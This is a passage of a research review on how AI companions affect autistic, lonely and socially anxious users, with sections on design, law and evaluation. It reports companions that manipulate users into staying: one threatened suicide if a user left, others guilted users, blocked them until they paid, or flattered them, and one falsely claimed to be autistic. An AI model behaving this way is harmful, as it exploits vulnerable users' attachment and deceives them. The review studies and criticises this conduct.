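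Gupta and Buryi (2026) come closest to a replication in *How Frontier LLMs Adapt to Neurodivergence Context*. They asked GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 a set of 24 questions, including some about how to act more normal. The models were given no information about the user, a profile of a neurodivergent user, or that profile plus explicit instructions, including one not to advise masking. Two language models then scored each answer from 0 to 4 for how strongly it encouraged masking.

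The profile alone made the answers longer and more structured, but it hardly affected advice to mask. Claude's score went from 0.56 to 0.58 and GPT-5's from 0.78 to 0.76. With the instructions, the scores fell to 0.31 for Claude and 0.50 for GPT-5, though another passage in the paper gives 0.29 and 0.40. A company therefore can't rely on these models to infer from a diagnosis that a user might not want to mask.

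The test provides little evidence about stereotyping, because the two judges disagreed so much about which answers were stereotyped or infantilising that their scores are unusable, and no autistic person rated the answers. The instruction against masking also creates a version of the dilemma. In one test question, a user's boss kept telling them to "read the room". With the instructions in place, both models rejected the idea of acting normal and offered ways to work out what the boss meant. Many autistic users would welcome this, but someone who fears losing their job may have good reasons to want help fitting in for one meeting.

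Disclosing social anxiety has different effects again. Fong, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Reading Too Much Into It?*, asked eight models, mostly older open ones, to suggest explanations for ambiguous behaviour in 604 stories, such as a colleague walking past without a greeting. When the user disclosed social anxiety, the share of negative explanations rose from 30.5% to 33.6%, and the share that reflected well on the user also rose, from 18.2% to 21.3%. A model might suggest that the colleague had received bad news and that the behaviour had nothing to do with the user.

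The simulated user then asked about the same event three more times. The models' answers became more certain and more reassuring, although the user had added no new information about what happened. This occurred whether or not the user disclosed autism, but it matters most for a socially anxious person who keeps asking whether a colleague is angry, because the fourth answer may sound sure of something the chatbot has no way to verify.

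## Weighing accessibility against dependence in design and law

Cautious advice can help one autistic user avoid a miserable evening but lead another to lose a friendship. Similarly, an AI companion can make conversation possible for someone who finds people exhausting, but it can also become hard to give up. People therefore disagree about whether to make companions easier to use, steer users back towards people, or discourage companions altogether.

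### Accommodation, temporary support or rejection

An accommodation is a change that lets a disabled person do something on more equal terms, such as written instructions for an employee who struggles to follow spoken ones. AI companions arguably qualify for some autistic adults, who can use them to talk without noise, time pressure or masking. Supporters of this view can add that other adults may spend their evenings with a dog or the television without having to justify it or show that they are becoming more sociable.

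One objection to comparing AI companions to wheelchair ramps is that a companion's maker may earn more from longer conversations, while nobody earns more when someone spends longer on a ramp. Muldoon and Parke (2025), in *Cruel companionship*, argue that these products turn intimacy into a commodity through emotionally manipulative design. That is a good reason to regulate the products, but it doesn't show that a disabled person was wrong to want one. A harder objection is that employers and families might treat the chatbot as a reason not to change anything themselves.

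*Can Chatbot Companions Alleviate Loneliness in Autistic Users?* accepts companions as temporary support, provided that designers treat autistic ways of communicating as legitimate. For example, a chatbot might help someone through a lonely winter while they look for a local board game group, and it succeeds if they find one. Ma and colleagues have a similar worry about practical help, arguing that ChatGPT could turn from a "temporary scaffold to a permanent prosthetic" if autistic users no longer plan and start tasks themselves.

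But there is nothing wrong with a permanent prosthetic, and someone with an artificial leg shouldn't be expected to give it up. Ma and colleagues did not measure whether anyone's planning got worse, and a person who has struggled to start tasks for thirty years may gain little from struggling more. Calling the support temporary also assumes that something better will replace it. If a user has no group to join and no friend to call, a deadline for ending the support could leave them with nobody.

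Autistics for Autistics (A4A Ontario), a Canadian self-advocacy organisation, rejects AI companions outright. In November, its board published *Canada's Autistic Self-advocacy Organization Opposes AI Chatbots (Agents) in Autism Therapy* (2026), which describes therapy where an AI toy plays with children as young as three while the therapist watches on monitors in another room. The board believes such programs exist only to save therapy centres money. The statement is mainly about therapy, but the board also opposes "AI friendships & AI relationships" because "People need people".

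The board's best argument is the one about money, and it could apply to adults too. If a local authority can record that a lonely autistic man has a chatbot, it has an excuse to cut the support worker who takes him swimming. His neighbour might then lose her support worker too, even though she never wanted a chatbot. Individual choice is a poor answer to this, because one person's choice can leave others with fewer options.

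The board is less convincing about what a person should do when no human company is available. It cites no evidence about adults who use AI companions. The French trial of daily AI conversations gives the board's position some support, but the trial's result is an average across adults in general.

A4A Ontario says it is the first autistic-led organisation to issue a statement against AI bots in autism therapy, and hopes others will follow, so its position can't represent autistic organisations in general. The statement also doesn't call for a legal ban on adults' use. Someone could agree that AI companions are a poor substitute for friends and still think disabled adults should be free to choose an AI companion.

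### When reliance is harmless

Relying on something is not harmful in itself. A very short-sighted woman may wear glasses for sixteen hours a day and be unable to manage without them, but few people would consider her reliance a problem, because the glasses help her do what she wants, she can replace them within days, and wearing them doesn't stop her from doing anything else she values.

Other habits keep people from things they want. Knox and colleagues give the example of handing a cigarette to someone who wants one now but also wants to stop smoking. The smoker gets what they asked for, but quitting, which they may care about more, becomes harder.

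Suppose two autistic men, Daniel and Martin, each talk to an AI companion for two hours every evening. Daniel used to spend those hours alone and often upset. He still has lunch with his sister on Sundays, skips the companion when he is tired and is happy with the arrangement. Martin used to sing in a choir on Thursdays and misses it. Every week since January he has promised himself that he will go back, but he stays at home with the companion instead. Counting hours would not show that Daniel's companion is more like an accessibility aid, while Martin's use is more like dependence. The following questions would help to distinguish them.

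| Question about the user | Suggests harmless reliance | Suggests harm |
|---|---|---|
| Can they stop when they mean to? | Yes, and they sometimes do | They have tried several times and failed |
| What would they otherwise be doing? | Sitting alone and worrying | Something they miss |
| Have they lost an ability? | Only one they are glad not to need | They can't send an email unaided, and they mind |
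| What if the companion disappeared? | Another tool would do | They would be distressed for months |

The last question is more about future risk than present harm. Andrea grieved for her Replika companion after an update, but until then she may have been better off with it than without it.

Users can have mixed experiences of AI support. *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 202 American adults who had experienced mental health problems in the past year and had used AI for emotional support. The survey did not recruit participants for being autistic. One participant used AI to organise their thoughts before therapy, which seems sensible, but also had trouble stopping and felt distressed about needing it.

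The survey results are also a reason not to judge reliance by the amount of use. Of the participants, 54% said that a chatbot had encouraged harmful behaviour, discouraged them from talking to others or reinforced an unfounded belief. People who used AI for emotional support more often were no more likely to report this (r = 0.07). Such reports were more common among people who had recently had active suicidal thoughts (67%) than among those who had not (44%).

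### Companions that resist being left

Martin's trouble stopping could come from the companion as much as from him. For *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, Chen and Hiniker (2026) interviewed 16 people who had been in romantic relationships with AI companions as young adults. Thirteen also shared extracts from their conversations. Many of the companions ended their messages with another question, and some demanded reassurance or objected to the user's human partner. When a 21-year-old woman tried to leave a companion that had become insulting and possessive, it replied, "If you leave me, I'm gonna kill myself." The threat left her afraid to try another AI relationship.

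Another user had based that companion on a book character with a mental illness, so the threat may have been part of the role. But ChatGPT, a general assistant, also put milder pressure on a user. When a man told it he was tired of studying, it replied that this made it wonder whether he would stop talking to it once his life improved. On a different app, a woman's companion would block her after an argument. She used up her free messages winning it back and then had to pay for more.

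One participant described both a benefit and a loss of control. He told a companion on the app Kindroid that his family didn't understand his autism, and it claimed to be autistic and to have had the same problem with its own family. He felt they could relate to each other and thought the $40 he paid was worth it for his mental health. But he had decided to leave Kindroid and couldn't stick to that decision, because the characters' moving faces seemed so lifelike.

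Chen and Hiniker conclude that companies design companions to hold on to their users. The conversations are good evidence of the behaviour but weaker evidence that companies intended it, since a model trained on romantic fiction could produce pleading messages without anyone planning them. Even then, the company could profit from these messages and could stop them. The study is also too small to show how common such behaviour is, and the researchers approached some participants because they had already posted about their relationships.

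Companies should let people leave without pleading with them or making them feel guilty, as Chen and Hiniker recommend. Users would lose almost nothing, because anyone who wants to stay still can. Constant follow-up questions are harder to judge, because they may keep a tired person up past midnight but can also help someone who never knows what to say next. A setting to turn them off would suit both.

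### Breaks, reminders and suggestions to contact people

A time limit interrupts a conversation before it takes up the whole evening. The evidence for limits is indirect. Giving up AI altogether made people slightly less lonely in the trial by Zhao and colleagues, but a reminder to take a break is a much smaller change. A strict limit could also cut someone off during a sensory meltdown, or when they can't speak and are using the chatbot to communicate. Letting users set and override their own limits would avoid this. Martin could block the companion on Thursday evenings, and Daniel could set no limit.

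Reminders that a companion is an AI are meant to correct a false belief that many attached users don't hold. One of Chen and Hiniker's participants said that he and his companion both knew she was virtual, but he still felt "deeply, deeply moved" when she wished she could cook for him. Another participant's companion told her that it "truly existed". A notice that she was not talking to a human would not have contradicted this, because an AI can exist without being human. Preventing the companion from making claims about its feelings or inner life would address the problem more directly. Frequent pop-ups could also annoy users who already know they are talking to an AI, and distract them when they are upset.

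Chatbots could counter displacement by suggesting that users contact other people, but whom they suggest seems to matter. In the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues, 89% of participants had seen a chatbot recommend professional or crisis support. Those who saw this more often were no more likely to contact a professional afterwards (odds ratio 1.09, uncertainty range 0.66 to 1.86). Suggestions to contact a friend, relative or peer were associated with about twice the odds of contacting someone they trusted (2.00, range 1.34 to 3.49).

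This doesn't establish that the suggestions worked. A chatbot is more likely to suggest calling a sister if the user has mentioned one, and someone with a sister is more likely to call her anyway. Referrals to professionals may also have added little, since 71% of participants were already in therapy or taking psychiatric medication.

The participants' reasons for using AI suggest a better kind of prompt. Not wanting to burden or worry another person was a reason for 62%, while only 40% said they had no one they trusted to talk to. Asking "Have you thought about calling a friend?" doesn't help with the fear of being a burden. Varadarajan and colleagues suggest that a chatbot could help the user choose someone safe, write a short message and ask whether that person has time to talk. A written message would also suit an autistic user who finds phone calls exhausting. Even a well-written prompt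 could be a painful reminder for a user with no friends, so the chatbot should first ask whether there is anyone they would like to contact.

### Less flattery and clearer wording

Making a companion agree less often could stop it from confirming a user's false beliefs or encouraging the user to avoid what they fear. When one of Chen and Hiniker's participants said she gave up easily, her companion answered that "backing away when things get difficult isn't weakness". She came to trust it more and asked for its judgement more often. A socially anxious user might take the same reply as permission to avoid parties altogether.

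Of the 15 chatbot behaviours in the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues, flattery and excessive agreement were most strongly correlated with negative outcomes (r = 0.39). Participants rated honesty about uncertainty as the most important of seven chatbot qualities and warmth as the least important, although warmth still averaged 4.0 out of 5. The correlation doesn't show that these behaviours caused the outcomes, and people who say they value honesty may still return to a chatbot that flatters them.

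Ma and colleagues propose separating emotional validation from fact-checking. This matters particularly for autistic users, because relatives and doctors have spent years telling some of them that they are wrong about their own experience. A companion would do the same if it disputed a user's complaint that the office is too loud. It should accept that the noise is painful but question the user's certainty that a colleague is making it on purpose.

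Chatbot settings could let users choose literal wording, a factual tone or shorter answers. The test by Gupta and Buryi suggests that giving a chatbot direct instructions works better than mentioning a diagnosis. Companies should therefore offer everyone separate settings rather than a single "autism mode", which would treat all autistic people alike and require them to disclose their diagnosis. The main drawback is that choosing settings takes effort. Someone who has trouble starting tasks may never open the menu, so the chatbot could offer the choices in its first conversation.

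### Notice of changes and keeping an old version

Advance notice of a personality change gives users time to save conversations, say goodbye or try an alternative. It doesn't prevent distress, as the protests over GPT-4o's announced retirement showed, and some users might dread the change while they wait. But without notice, someone who depends on predictability could open the app and find a companion they no longer recognize.

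An option to keep the old version would go further and might have spared Andrea her loss. However, the old version may be more dangerous. GPT-4o, for example, had encouraged one user's delusion. A company could try to keep a companion's name, memories and writing style while improving how it handles delusions and suicidal thoughts. It is unclear whether users would accept the result as the same companion. Running old models also costs money, and a company that goes bankrupt can't keep them running.

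### What the law requires in December 2026

Of the laws discussed here, the European Union's AI Act is the only one known to mention disability. It bans AI systems that exploit a person's vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. The ban applies only if the system materially distorts the person's behaviour in a way that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. It covers adults and has applied since February 2025.

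A company can break this rule without intending to, because the Act covers a system's effects as well as its purpose. But the rule may be difficult to apply to companions. Suppose a chatbot begs every user to stay, and an autistic man finds this especially hard to resist. A regulator would have to show that the chatbot exploited a vulnerability due to his disability and that significant harm was likely. It is also unclear whether being lonely counts as a "social situation".

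In the United States, states make most of the rules. *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) lists three states whose companion laws were in force by September and nine whose laws start in 2027. The table uses *Senate Bill No. 243* (California Legislature, 2025) for California, AGORA's copy of the state's first companion law, *New York Senate Bill S3008C* (2025), for New York, and Gluck's *Comparison of Chatbot Laws* (2026) for Oregon and Washington. For China, it uses a law firm's summary, Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026).

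| Law | In force | What it requires for adults | Disability |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Since February 2025 | No harmful exploitation of vulnerabilities | Named |
| New York, 2025 law | Yes | Notice that the companion isn't human, at the start and every three hours; suicide protocol | Not mentioned |
| California, SB 243 | Since January 2026 | Notice if a reasonable person would be misled; suicide protocol | Not mentioned |
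| China, interim measures | Since July 2026 | No inducing dependence or obstructing exit; notice before closure | Not in Latham & Watkins' summary |
| Washington, HB 2225 | From January 2027 | Notice at the start and every three hours; self-harm protocol | Not in Gluck's comparison |
| Oregon, SB 1546 | From January 2027 | Notice if a reasonable person would think it human; self-harm protocol | Not in Gluck's comparison |

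The American laws give adults mainly notices and crisis referrals, which have the weakest evidence behind them. Stronger rules protect only minors. From January, Oregon and Washington will require companies to take reasonable measures to stop companions from responding with simulated distress or guilt when a minor wants to leave. The woman whose companion threatened suicide was 21, so neither rule would cover someone her age.

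Legal definitions also matter, because most people who turn to AI for company use general assistants. Gluck notes that California's definition could include these assistants. New York's 2025 law excludes systems designed and marketed mainly for efficiency, research or technical assistance, so the maker of a general assistant could argue that the law doesn't apply.

New York's governor signed a stricter law in October 2026 that takes effect on January 1. *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026) reports that it prohibits a dozen "unsafe AI companion features" for users under 18. These include pretending to be a friend, according to *New law signed by Hochul bans AI chatbots pretending to be human* (Yanes, 2026). *New York Told Chatbots to Stop Pretending to Care* (Brinsa, 2026) also lists simulated emotions, flattery and using something a child confided the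 day before.

The law could also affect adults. Brinsa interprets it as saying that it can apply to general assistants, and that companies must give every user the child's version until they establish that the user is an adult. California took a similar approach in September with Adam's Law, which requires companies either to determine every user's age or to give everyone the protections meant for minors (Eichen and Leong, *Adam's Law*, 2026). An autistic adult in New York who can't or won't prove their age might therefore lose a companion's memory of what they have confided, and have to explain their needs again every day.

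China's rules protect adults most directly. They prohibit companies from inducing emotional dependence, damaging users' real relationships or prolonging a conversation after the user asks to leave. Companies must send a reminder after every two hours of continuous use to users who show signs of excessive dependence. They must also let users copy their chat history and must announce in advance that a service will close, but Latham & Watkins mention no duty to give notice before changing a companion's personality. The fines are small, at most about $15,000 in ordinary cases and about $30,000 if someone's life or health is harmed.

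These rules could also harm some of the people they protect. They forbid companies to design a companion to replace real social interaction, which could rule out the companion Daniel is happy with. If a company detects a risk of suicide, it must contact the user's guardian or emergency contact. About a fifth of the participants in the American survey had turned to AI partly because they feared what would happen if they told a professional. One worried that, if they were hospitalized, nobody would look after their husband, who had Alzheimer's. Under China's rule, someone in that position might not tell the chatbot either.

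Lawmakers could add autistic adults to the groups who get special protection, but companies would then have to find out who is autistic, by asking or by guessing from conversations. Telling a chatbot that you are autistic can also make its advice more cautious than you want. A rule that stops companions from using guilt or threats to keep any adult from leaving would protect autistic users without identifying them. Extending New York's ban on simulated friendship to adults would take away companionship that some of them have deliberately chosen.

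## How evaluations could represent these users

Companies and lawmakers need to know how AI companions affect autistic, lonely and socially anxious users in order to protect them. Most tests give one result for all users, which can look good even when a few are badly harmed.

Suppose 1,000 people use a new companion for two months and rate their well-being before and after. Of these, 970 gain 0.2 points and 30 lose 1.0. The average change is still a gain:

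(970 × 0.2 − 30 × 1.0) ÷ 1,000 = 0.164

The average would have been 0.2 if everyone had gained, so the harm to the 30 users hardly shows. The average would stay positive until 167 of the 1,000 users were losing a full point each.

If all 30 were autistic, separate results for autistic users would reveal the problem. In practice, some autistic users would probably do well and some non-autistic users would do badly, so an average for autistic users could hide harm too. A useful report would also give the share of people in each group who got clearly worse.

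### Why ordinary trials include too few autistic people

The four-week ChatGPT trial by Fang and colleagues had 981 participants. If 2% to 3% of them were autistic, slightly more than in the general population, the trial included about 20 to 30 autistic people, or two or three in each of its nine groups.

The number of people a trial needs depends on the size of the effect it is looking for. To compare two equal groups, researchers can use this formula:

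people in each group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ d²

The 1.96 corresponds to the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting an effect of size d if it exists. Detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations takes about 175 people in each group, or 350 autistic people in total. A trial with only 15 in each group could not reliably detect a difference smaller than about one standard deviation, which is four times the relief that De Freitas and colleagues found after 15 minutes with a companion.

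A trial that didn't specifically recruit autistic people would need between 11,700 and 17,500 participants to include 350 of them. Of the trials covered here, only the French one, with 12,365 participants, was close to that size. Recruiting autistic people deliberately requires far fewer participants. Showing that a companion affects autistic people differently from others takes more participants than measuring its effect on autistic people alone. To detect a difference of 0.3 between the effects on autistic and non-autistic people, researchers would need about 1,400 people, half of them autistic.

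Lonely and socially anxious people are more common than autistic people, so an ordinary trial may already include enough of them. Researchers then only have to measure loneliness and social anxiety at the start and report results for these groups separately.

### What developers test now

In October 2025, OpenAI introduced a test of emotional reliance, which checks whether a model's replies break the company's rules on unhealthy dependence on or attachment to ChatGPT. OpenAI's system card *GPT-5.6* (2026), a report on the model's abilities and safety, describes a harder version. A simulated user, a language model told to play a person, has a long conversation with ChatGPT and adapts to its replies. The score is the share of ChatGPT's messages that follow the rules.

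GPT-5.6 Sol scored 96.1%, compared with 98.9% for the model it replaced. OpenAI calls these results comparable because the difference was not statistically significant. If the difference is real, the share of messages that break the rules has more than tripled, from 1.1% to 3.9%. If each reply had an independent 3.9% chance of breaking a rule, 55% of conversations with 20 replies would contain at least one violation. Violations more likely come in clusters, so fewer users would encounter them, but those who did would see several. The published score doesn't show how the violations are distributed.

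OpenAI designed these conversations to be difficult, so the scores don't show how often ChatGPT breaks the rules in everyday use. When the company tried the new model with real users, it saw no increase in undesirable replies about emotional reliance. But if it looked only at the overall rate, it could have missed an increase among a few isolated users.

Responses to emotional reliance can vary a great deal between models. OpenAI reports that its voice model GPT-Live-1 followed the rules on emotional reliance 91% of the time on difficult synthetic prompts, compared with 72% for an older voice model.

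OpenAI splits its emotional-reliance results only by age. On a separate test for users under 18, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.1%, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a further improvement a month later. Under OpenAI's rules, models should not encourage exclusive or dependency-forming relationships with users of any age. With teenagers, they must also avoid romantic roleplay and avoid presenting themselves as a substitute for real relationships. OpenAI could report separate results in the same way for simulated users who are isolated or take words literally.

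Anthropic also uses simulated users. According to its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, its policy experts describe a person's character, aims and tactics, and another Claude model plays that person. A conversation passes only if the tested model behaves appropriately throughout. On suicide and self-harm, 60% of conversations passed without the standing instructions that Anthropic gives Claude on its website, and 94% passed with them. The company that builds a companion on a model can therefore affect the companion's safety as much as the company that trained the model.

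The card's section on mental health covers self-harm and disordered eating but has no score for emotional reliance. However, reviewers noticed that in conversations about disordered eating, the new model was less likely than its predecessor to promise to always be available. Anthropic also tests for social bias with questions about age, race, disability and other characteristics, but publishes only overall figures, so a poor result on disability could go unnoticed.

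### Public tests of companionship

In *INTIMA*, Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite (2025) created a public test that includes neurodivergent users. They read 53 detailed Reddit posts about companionship with AI and listed what the users did, such as naming the chatbot or preferring it to people. Three language models then wrote messages illustrating each behaviour. One behaviour was identifying as neurodivergent, which 12 of the 368 messages illustrate.

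Kaffee and colleagues sent the messages to four models from 2025. Another model rated the replies for signs that they encouraged companionship, such as claims to have feelings, or set boundaries, such as suggestions to contact other people. All four models encouraged companionship more than they set boundaries. The published results combine the messages about neurodivergence with those about loneliness, grief and other vulnerabilities, so they don't show how the models treated neurodivergent users.

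A chatbot can also set too many boundaries. For example, a user who mentions being autistic and asks for help with a difficult email doesn't need a reminder to see friends. The test counts follow-up questions as a way of keeping users talking, but some users welcome them.

Other researchers have tried to improve on tests that use single messages and a single AI judge. *Beyond Small Talk* (2026) applies the same measures to conversations with invented characters and uses three AI judges, which gave three different ratings in only about 1.6% of cases. This makes the ratings more consistent, but all three judges could be wrong in the same way about what autistic people need. *CompanionBench* (2026) tests whole conversations in Chinese and English, because a relationship develops over many messages. Models built for role-play ranked near the bottom, although they were the most immersive.

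*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) includes a test of emotional dependence that scored ten models on criteria such as whether they express love, claim to have feelings or undermine the user's other relationships. It gives separate results for adults and teenagers.

### Scoring the same answer for different users

An answer that is safe for most people can be dangerous for someone in a difficult situation. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro for advice on health and money. They had another AI model score each answer from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7 (exceptionally safe), once for a generic user and once with a profile of a specific user's circumstances. People with professional experience in health or finance wrote the profiles, which covered low, medium and high vulnerability.

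Without a user profile, the judge scored the answers about 5, which counts as safe. It scored the same answers about 3, or somewhat unsafe, for highly vulnerable users and 5 to 6 for users with low vulnerability. The scores for a generic user were therefore close to those for someone with few problems.

Users may not be able to fully solve this by describing their situation. Kempermann and colleagues found that adding up to five facts about the user to each question did not fully close the gap between the scores with and without a profile. This was true both for facts that people said they would be likely to mention and for facts that professionals considered most relevant to safety.

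The study didn't cover companionship, but its method would suit it well. An AI judge could score the reply "Why not call a friend tonight?" once for a user with three close friends and again for a user with none. However, the researchers didn't formally check their AI judge against human experts, and such a judge can be biased. When Wohn and colleagues told models that a user was autistic, the models often recommended staying at home. A judge with the same bias might give a low score to good advice to accept an invitation. Autistic people should check a sample of the judge's scores before anyone relies on them.

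| Test | What it scores | Separate results |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August 2026 | Share of replies within the rules | Under-18s, on a separate test |
| Anthropic, September 2026 | Share of conversations appropriate throughout | No user groups in the mental health section |
| Kaffee and colleagues | Signs of encouraging companionship or setting boundaries | Four broad types of message |
| *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* | Specific behaviours linked to dependence | Adults and teenagers |
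| Kempermann and colleagues | Safety of the same answer for different people | Three levels of vulnerability |

### What makers of human-like AI know about neurodivergence

Developers may not test for problems they have never thought about. For *I Hadn't Thought About That* (2025), Rizvi, Bolds and colleagues interviewed 16 researchers, designers and engineers in the United States who worked on chatbots, robots and other human-like AI. Twelve had not considered what neurodivergent users might need. One said they could not predict how the system would affect autistic people because "I actually don't know enough, I guess, about autism." Several had made their products accessible to people with physical disabilities but had no answer when asked about neurodivergence.

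Some of them also had ideas about good communication that could make a companion worse for autistic users. One called text-only conversation "overly robotic", although many autistic people prefer text. Another wanted a system to be "cute, perky, and friendly", but some autistic adults in Carik and colleagues' survey preferred a factual tone. A developer who assumes everyone likes a perky chatbot would probably design a test that gives perky replies higher scores.

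Teams faced other obstacles besides ignorance. Six interviewees blamed their organisation's priorities, and others mentioned money, time or technical problems. Some machine learning specialists considered accessibility somebody else's job. One explained, "We weren't UI people; we were ML people". The sample was small, and some interviewees worked on tools for professionals, so the figure of 12 out of 16 may not apply to companies that make AI companions. But Rizvi and colleagues show how a team can leave out autistic users without anyone deciding to.

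### Four ways to include these users

Developers could recruit autistic and isolated participants, simulate them, study conversations that users donate, or pay autistic people to write and grade the tests. Each approach has different weaknesses.

| Approach | Main source of bias | Cost | Privacy risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiting participants | Volunteers are often educated and confident online | High | Moderate, because someone has to record who is autistic |
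| Simulated users | The model's stereotypes | Low | Low if the characters are invented |
| Donated conversations | Many users refuse to share | Moderate | High, because chats contain intimate details |
| Autistic people writing and grading tests | A few people stand in for a varied group | Moderate | Low, unless they grade real conversations |

Only a trial with recruited participants can show whether a companion makes people less lonely, because it can follow their lives outside the conversations. Paying 350 people $300 each would cost $105,000 before staff costs, which is little for a large AI company but a lot for a small one. Recruiting through autism groups would miss many undiagnosed people, and online adverts would miss isolated people who rarely go online. Libraries, doctors and home-care services could help reach them. A university could hold the diagnoses so that the company never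 learns which of its users are autistic.

Simulated users are the cheapest option, and nobody gets hurt if a companion responds badly to a suicidal character. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) gave the simulated user a mental health vulnerability and an aim, and instructed it to steer the conversation towards that aim without stating it. Among other things, the study rated whether the chatbot encouraged or allowed unhealthy dependence.

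To test a companion this way, a developer might describe a man who lives alone, takes hints literally and wants to talk every night. The simulator writes his opening message and his replies to the companion, and a judge then scores the conversation. The developer can repeat the test with only one detail changed, such as whether the man has a sister he could call, to see whether the companion suggests calling a sister only when he has one.

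A language model playing an autistic person may produce a stereotype. In Park and colleagues' simulation, the autistic students were grateful and dependent on others. If the simulator makes the same mistake, developers could train their companion to suit the stereotype instead of real autistic users. A simulated user also can't become lonelier or see friends less often, so simulations can test a companion's replies but not its effects on users' lives. They are best for finding obvious faults before real people use the product.

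Donated conversations show how people really write to their companions. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (Nguyen, Li and colleagues, 2026) drew on a survey of 303 adults who used Replika or Character.AI, of whom 167 agreed to donate their chats. After the team removed screenshots and role-play, 110 people remained, probably including only two or three autistic people. The chat histories were also often short. Among the 63 people whose chats had usable dates, half had histories covering about two and a half hours or less.

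Nguyen and colleagues assessed signs of overreliance separately from signs of harm. They defined overreliance as reliance that was becoming compulsive or exclusive, or was weakening the user's judgement. They found behaviour related to overreliance in 72 of 114 conversations and visible harm in 12, so at least 60 conversations contained signs of overreliance without visible harm. Some harm may have happened outside the chats, but a test that failed a companion at every sign of overreliance would probably raise many false alarms.

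The researchers protected donors by analysing the chats on their own computers and paraphrasing quotations. A chat that mentions a rare hobby and a small town could still identify the donor. It may also contain secrets about a husband or colleague who never agreed to take part.

Autistic people who write the tests can include situations that developers would miss. In *Data-Driven and Participatory Approaches toward Neuro-Inclusive AI*, Rizvi (2025) reviewed studies of robots for autistic people and found that most had not involved autistic people in the design, and nearly a fifth had not included their views at any stage. Only 13.9% used robots that didn't look human, although earlier research had found that autistic children prefer such robots.

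Autistic graders will not always agree. The 11 autistic adults whom Wohn and colleagues interviewed disagreed about whether cautious advice was helpful or patronising. Rizvi had nine people label sentences that might be prejudiced against autistic people, and they disagreed a lot about some of them. A developer should report this disagreement instead of averaging the ratings. If half the graders find a reply kind and half find it insulting, the companion should probably let users choose whether to get that kind of reply. Graders also need pay and the right to skip upsetting conversations.

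These approaches work best together. Autistic people can write the situations and check that the simulated users are believable. Evaluators can then use simulations to find the worst faults cheaply, a trial to measure the effects on people, and donated conversations to find what the simulations left out.

### Do questionnaires mean the same thing for autistic people?

Even a trial with enough autistic participants can mislead if they understand its questions differently from non-autistic participants. An autistic person may agree with the statement "I avoid parties" on a social anxiety questionnaire only because the music is painful. If a few statements like this add three points to autistic people's scores, they will seem more anxious than non-autistic people with the same fear of being judged.

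The extra three points would matter less in a randomised trial of only autistic people, because both groups would have them. But the statement would still make the questionnaire less sensitive. If a companion reduced someone's fear, their answer might not change, because the music would be as loud as before.

Questions about loneliness can have a similar problem. A person who says they don't feel part of a group of friends may be unhappy about it, or may prefer to see one friend at a time. "There are people I can turn to" could also puzzle someone who takes words literally, because it doesn't specify what they would turn to people for. The statements that Dagnino and colleagues quote illustrate the same weakness in dependence scales.

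To check for these problems, researchers can first ask autistic people to explain their answers aloud, which shows how they understood each question. They can then give the questionnaire to several hundred autistic and non-autistic people and compare those with the same total score. If the autistic people in this comparison agree with "I avoid parties" much more often, the statement measures something besides social anxiety. Psychologists call a questionnaire that works the same way in both groups measurement invariant.

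A developer should use a questionnaire that has been validated with autistic adults, or validate one itself. Results from autistic graduates may not apply to autistic people with an intellectual disability, who may need shorter questions or pictures. Questions about specific events also help, such as whether the person tried to stop using the companion last week and whether they managed it.

### A test plan for one companion

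Suppose a company wants to give its companion a longer memory and a warmer tone. It first pays a panel of autistic, isolated and socially anxious adults, including some who have quit using companions. The panel writes situations for simulated users and grades the companion's replies. The company fixes any obvious faults, such as the companion pleading with users to stay, and checks that people understand the safety advice.

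The company then recruits at least 350 people for each of four groups: autistic adults, socially isolated adults, socially anxious adults and adults who are none of these. Someone who is both autistic and isolated counts towards both groups, so the trial needs at most 1,400 people. The company records whether autistic participants have a diagnosis or identify themselves as autistic. It then randomly assigns each person to the new version or the current one.

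The trial lasts eight weeks, long enough to tell brief relief from lasting change. Participants use the companion as much as they like, whereas participants in the French trial were asked to have a conversation every day. The trial would need to add a group without a companion to test whether either version is better than none.

The panel chooses what to measure, which might include loneliness, sleep, contact with people the participant wants to see, and exhaustion from masking. At the start, each participant also names one thing they hope the companion will help with and one thing they don't want to lose. For example, a man might hope for company after midnight and not want to lose his Thursday choir practice. His answers would help the evaluation detect the loss of something he values without counting every evening alone as a failure.

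Researchers ask the same questions every two weeks and again three months after the trial. They also contact people who drop out, since some may have quit because the companion upset them. A clinician follows up with anyone who reports a crisis. Participants can keep their companion when the trial ends, because taking it away suddenly could cause the kind of grief Andrea felt after her Replika companion changed.

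### When harm to a small group should block release

The company needs to set its rule before it sees the results, while nobody knows whether the rule will delay the product. It could define clear harm as a rise in loneliness or distress of at least half a standard deviation by the end of the eight weeks. Some people would get worse over any eight weeks, so the rule has to compare clear harm between the two versions.

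Suppose 10% of autistic participants get clearly worse with the current version and 18% with the new one. With 175 people using each version, the increase is eight percentage points, with an uncertainty range of about 1 to 15. The company could use the following rule for each of the four groups:

- If the whole range is above zero, the company does not release the new version.
- If the whole range is below ten points, the company can release it as far as that group is concerned.
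- In any other case, it recruits more people from that group and continues the test.

In this example, the company would have to block the release even if the average user was doing better. The rule can still block a safe release or allow a harmful one, as this rough calculation shows.

| True effect on autistic users | Blocked | Test continues | Released |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra harm (10% with both versions) | 3% | 9% | 88% |
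| Extra harm (10% rises to 18%) | 58% | 34% | 8% |

The rule would rarely block a harmless version and would release the harmful one straight away about one time in twelve. But a limit of ten points is generous, because a version that harms several more autistic users in every hundred could still pass. To rule out an increase of five points, the company would need about 565 autistic people for each version. If that is too expensive, it could release the new version gradually and keep measuring.

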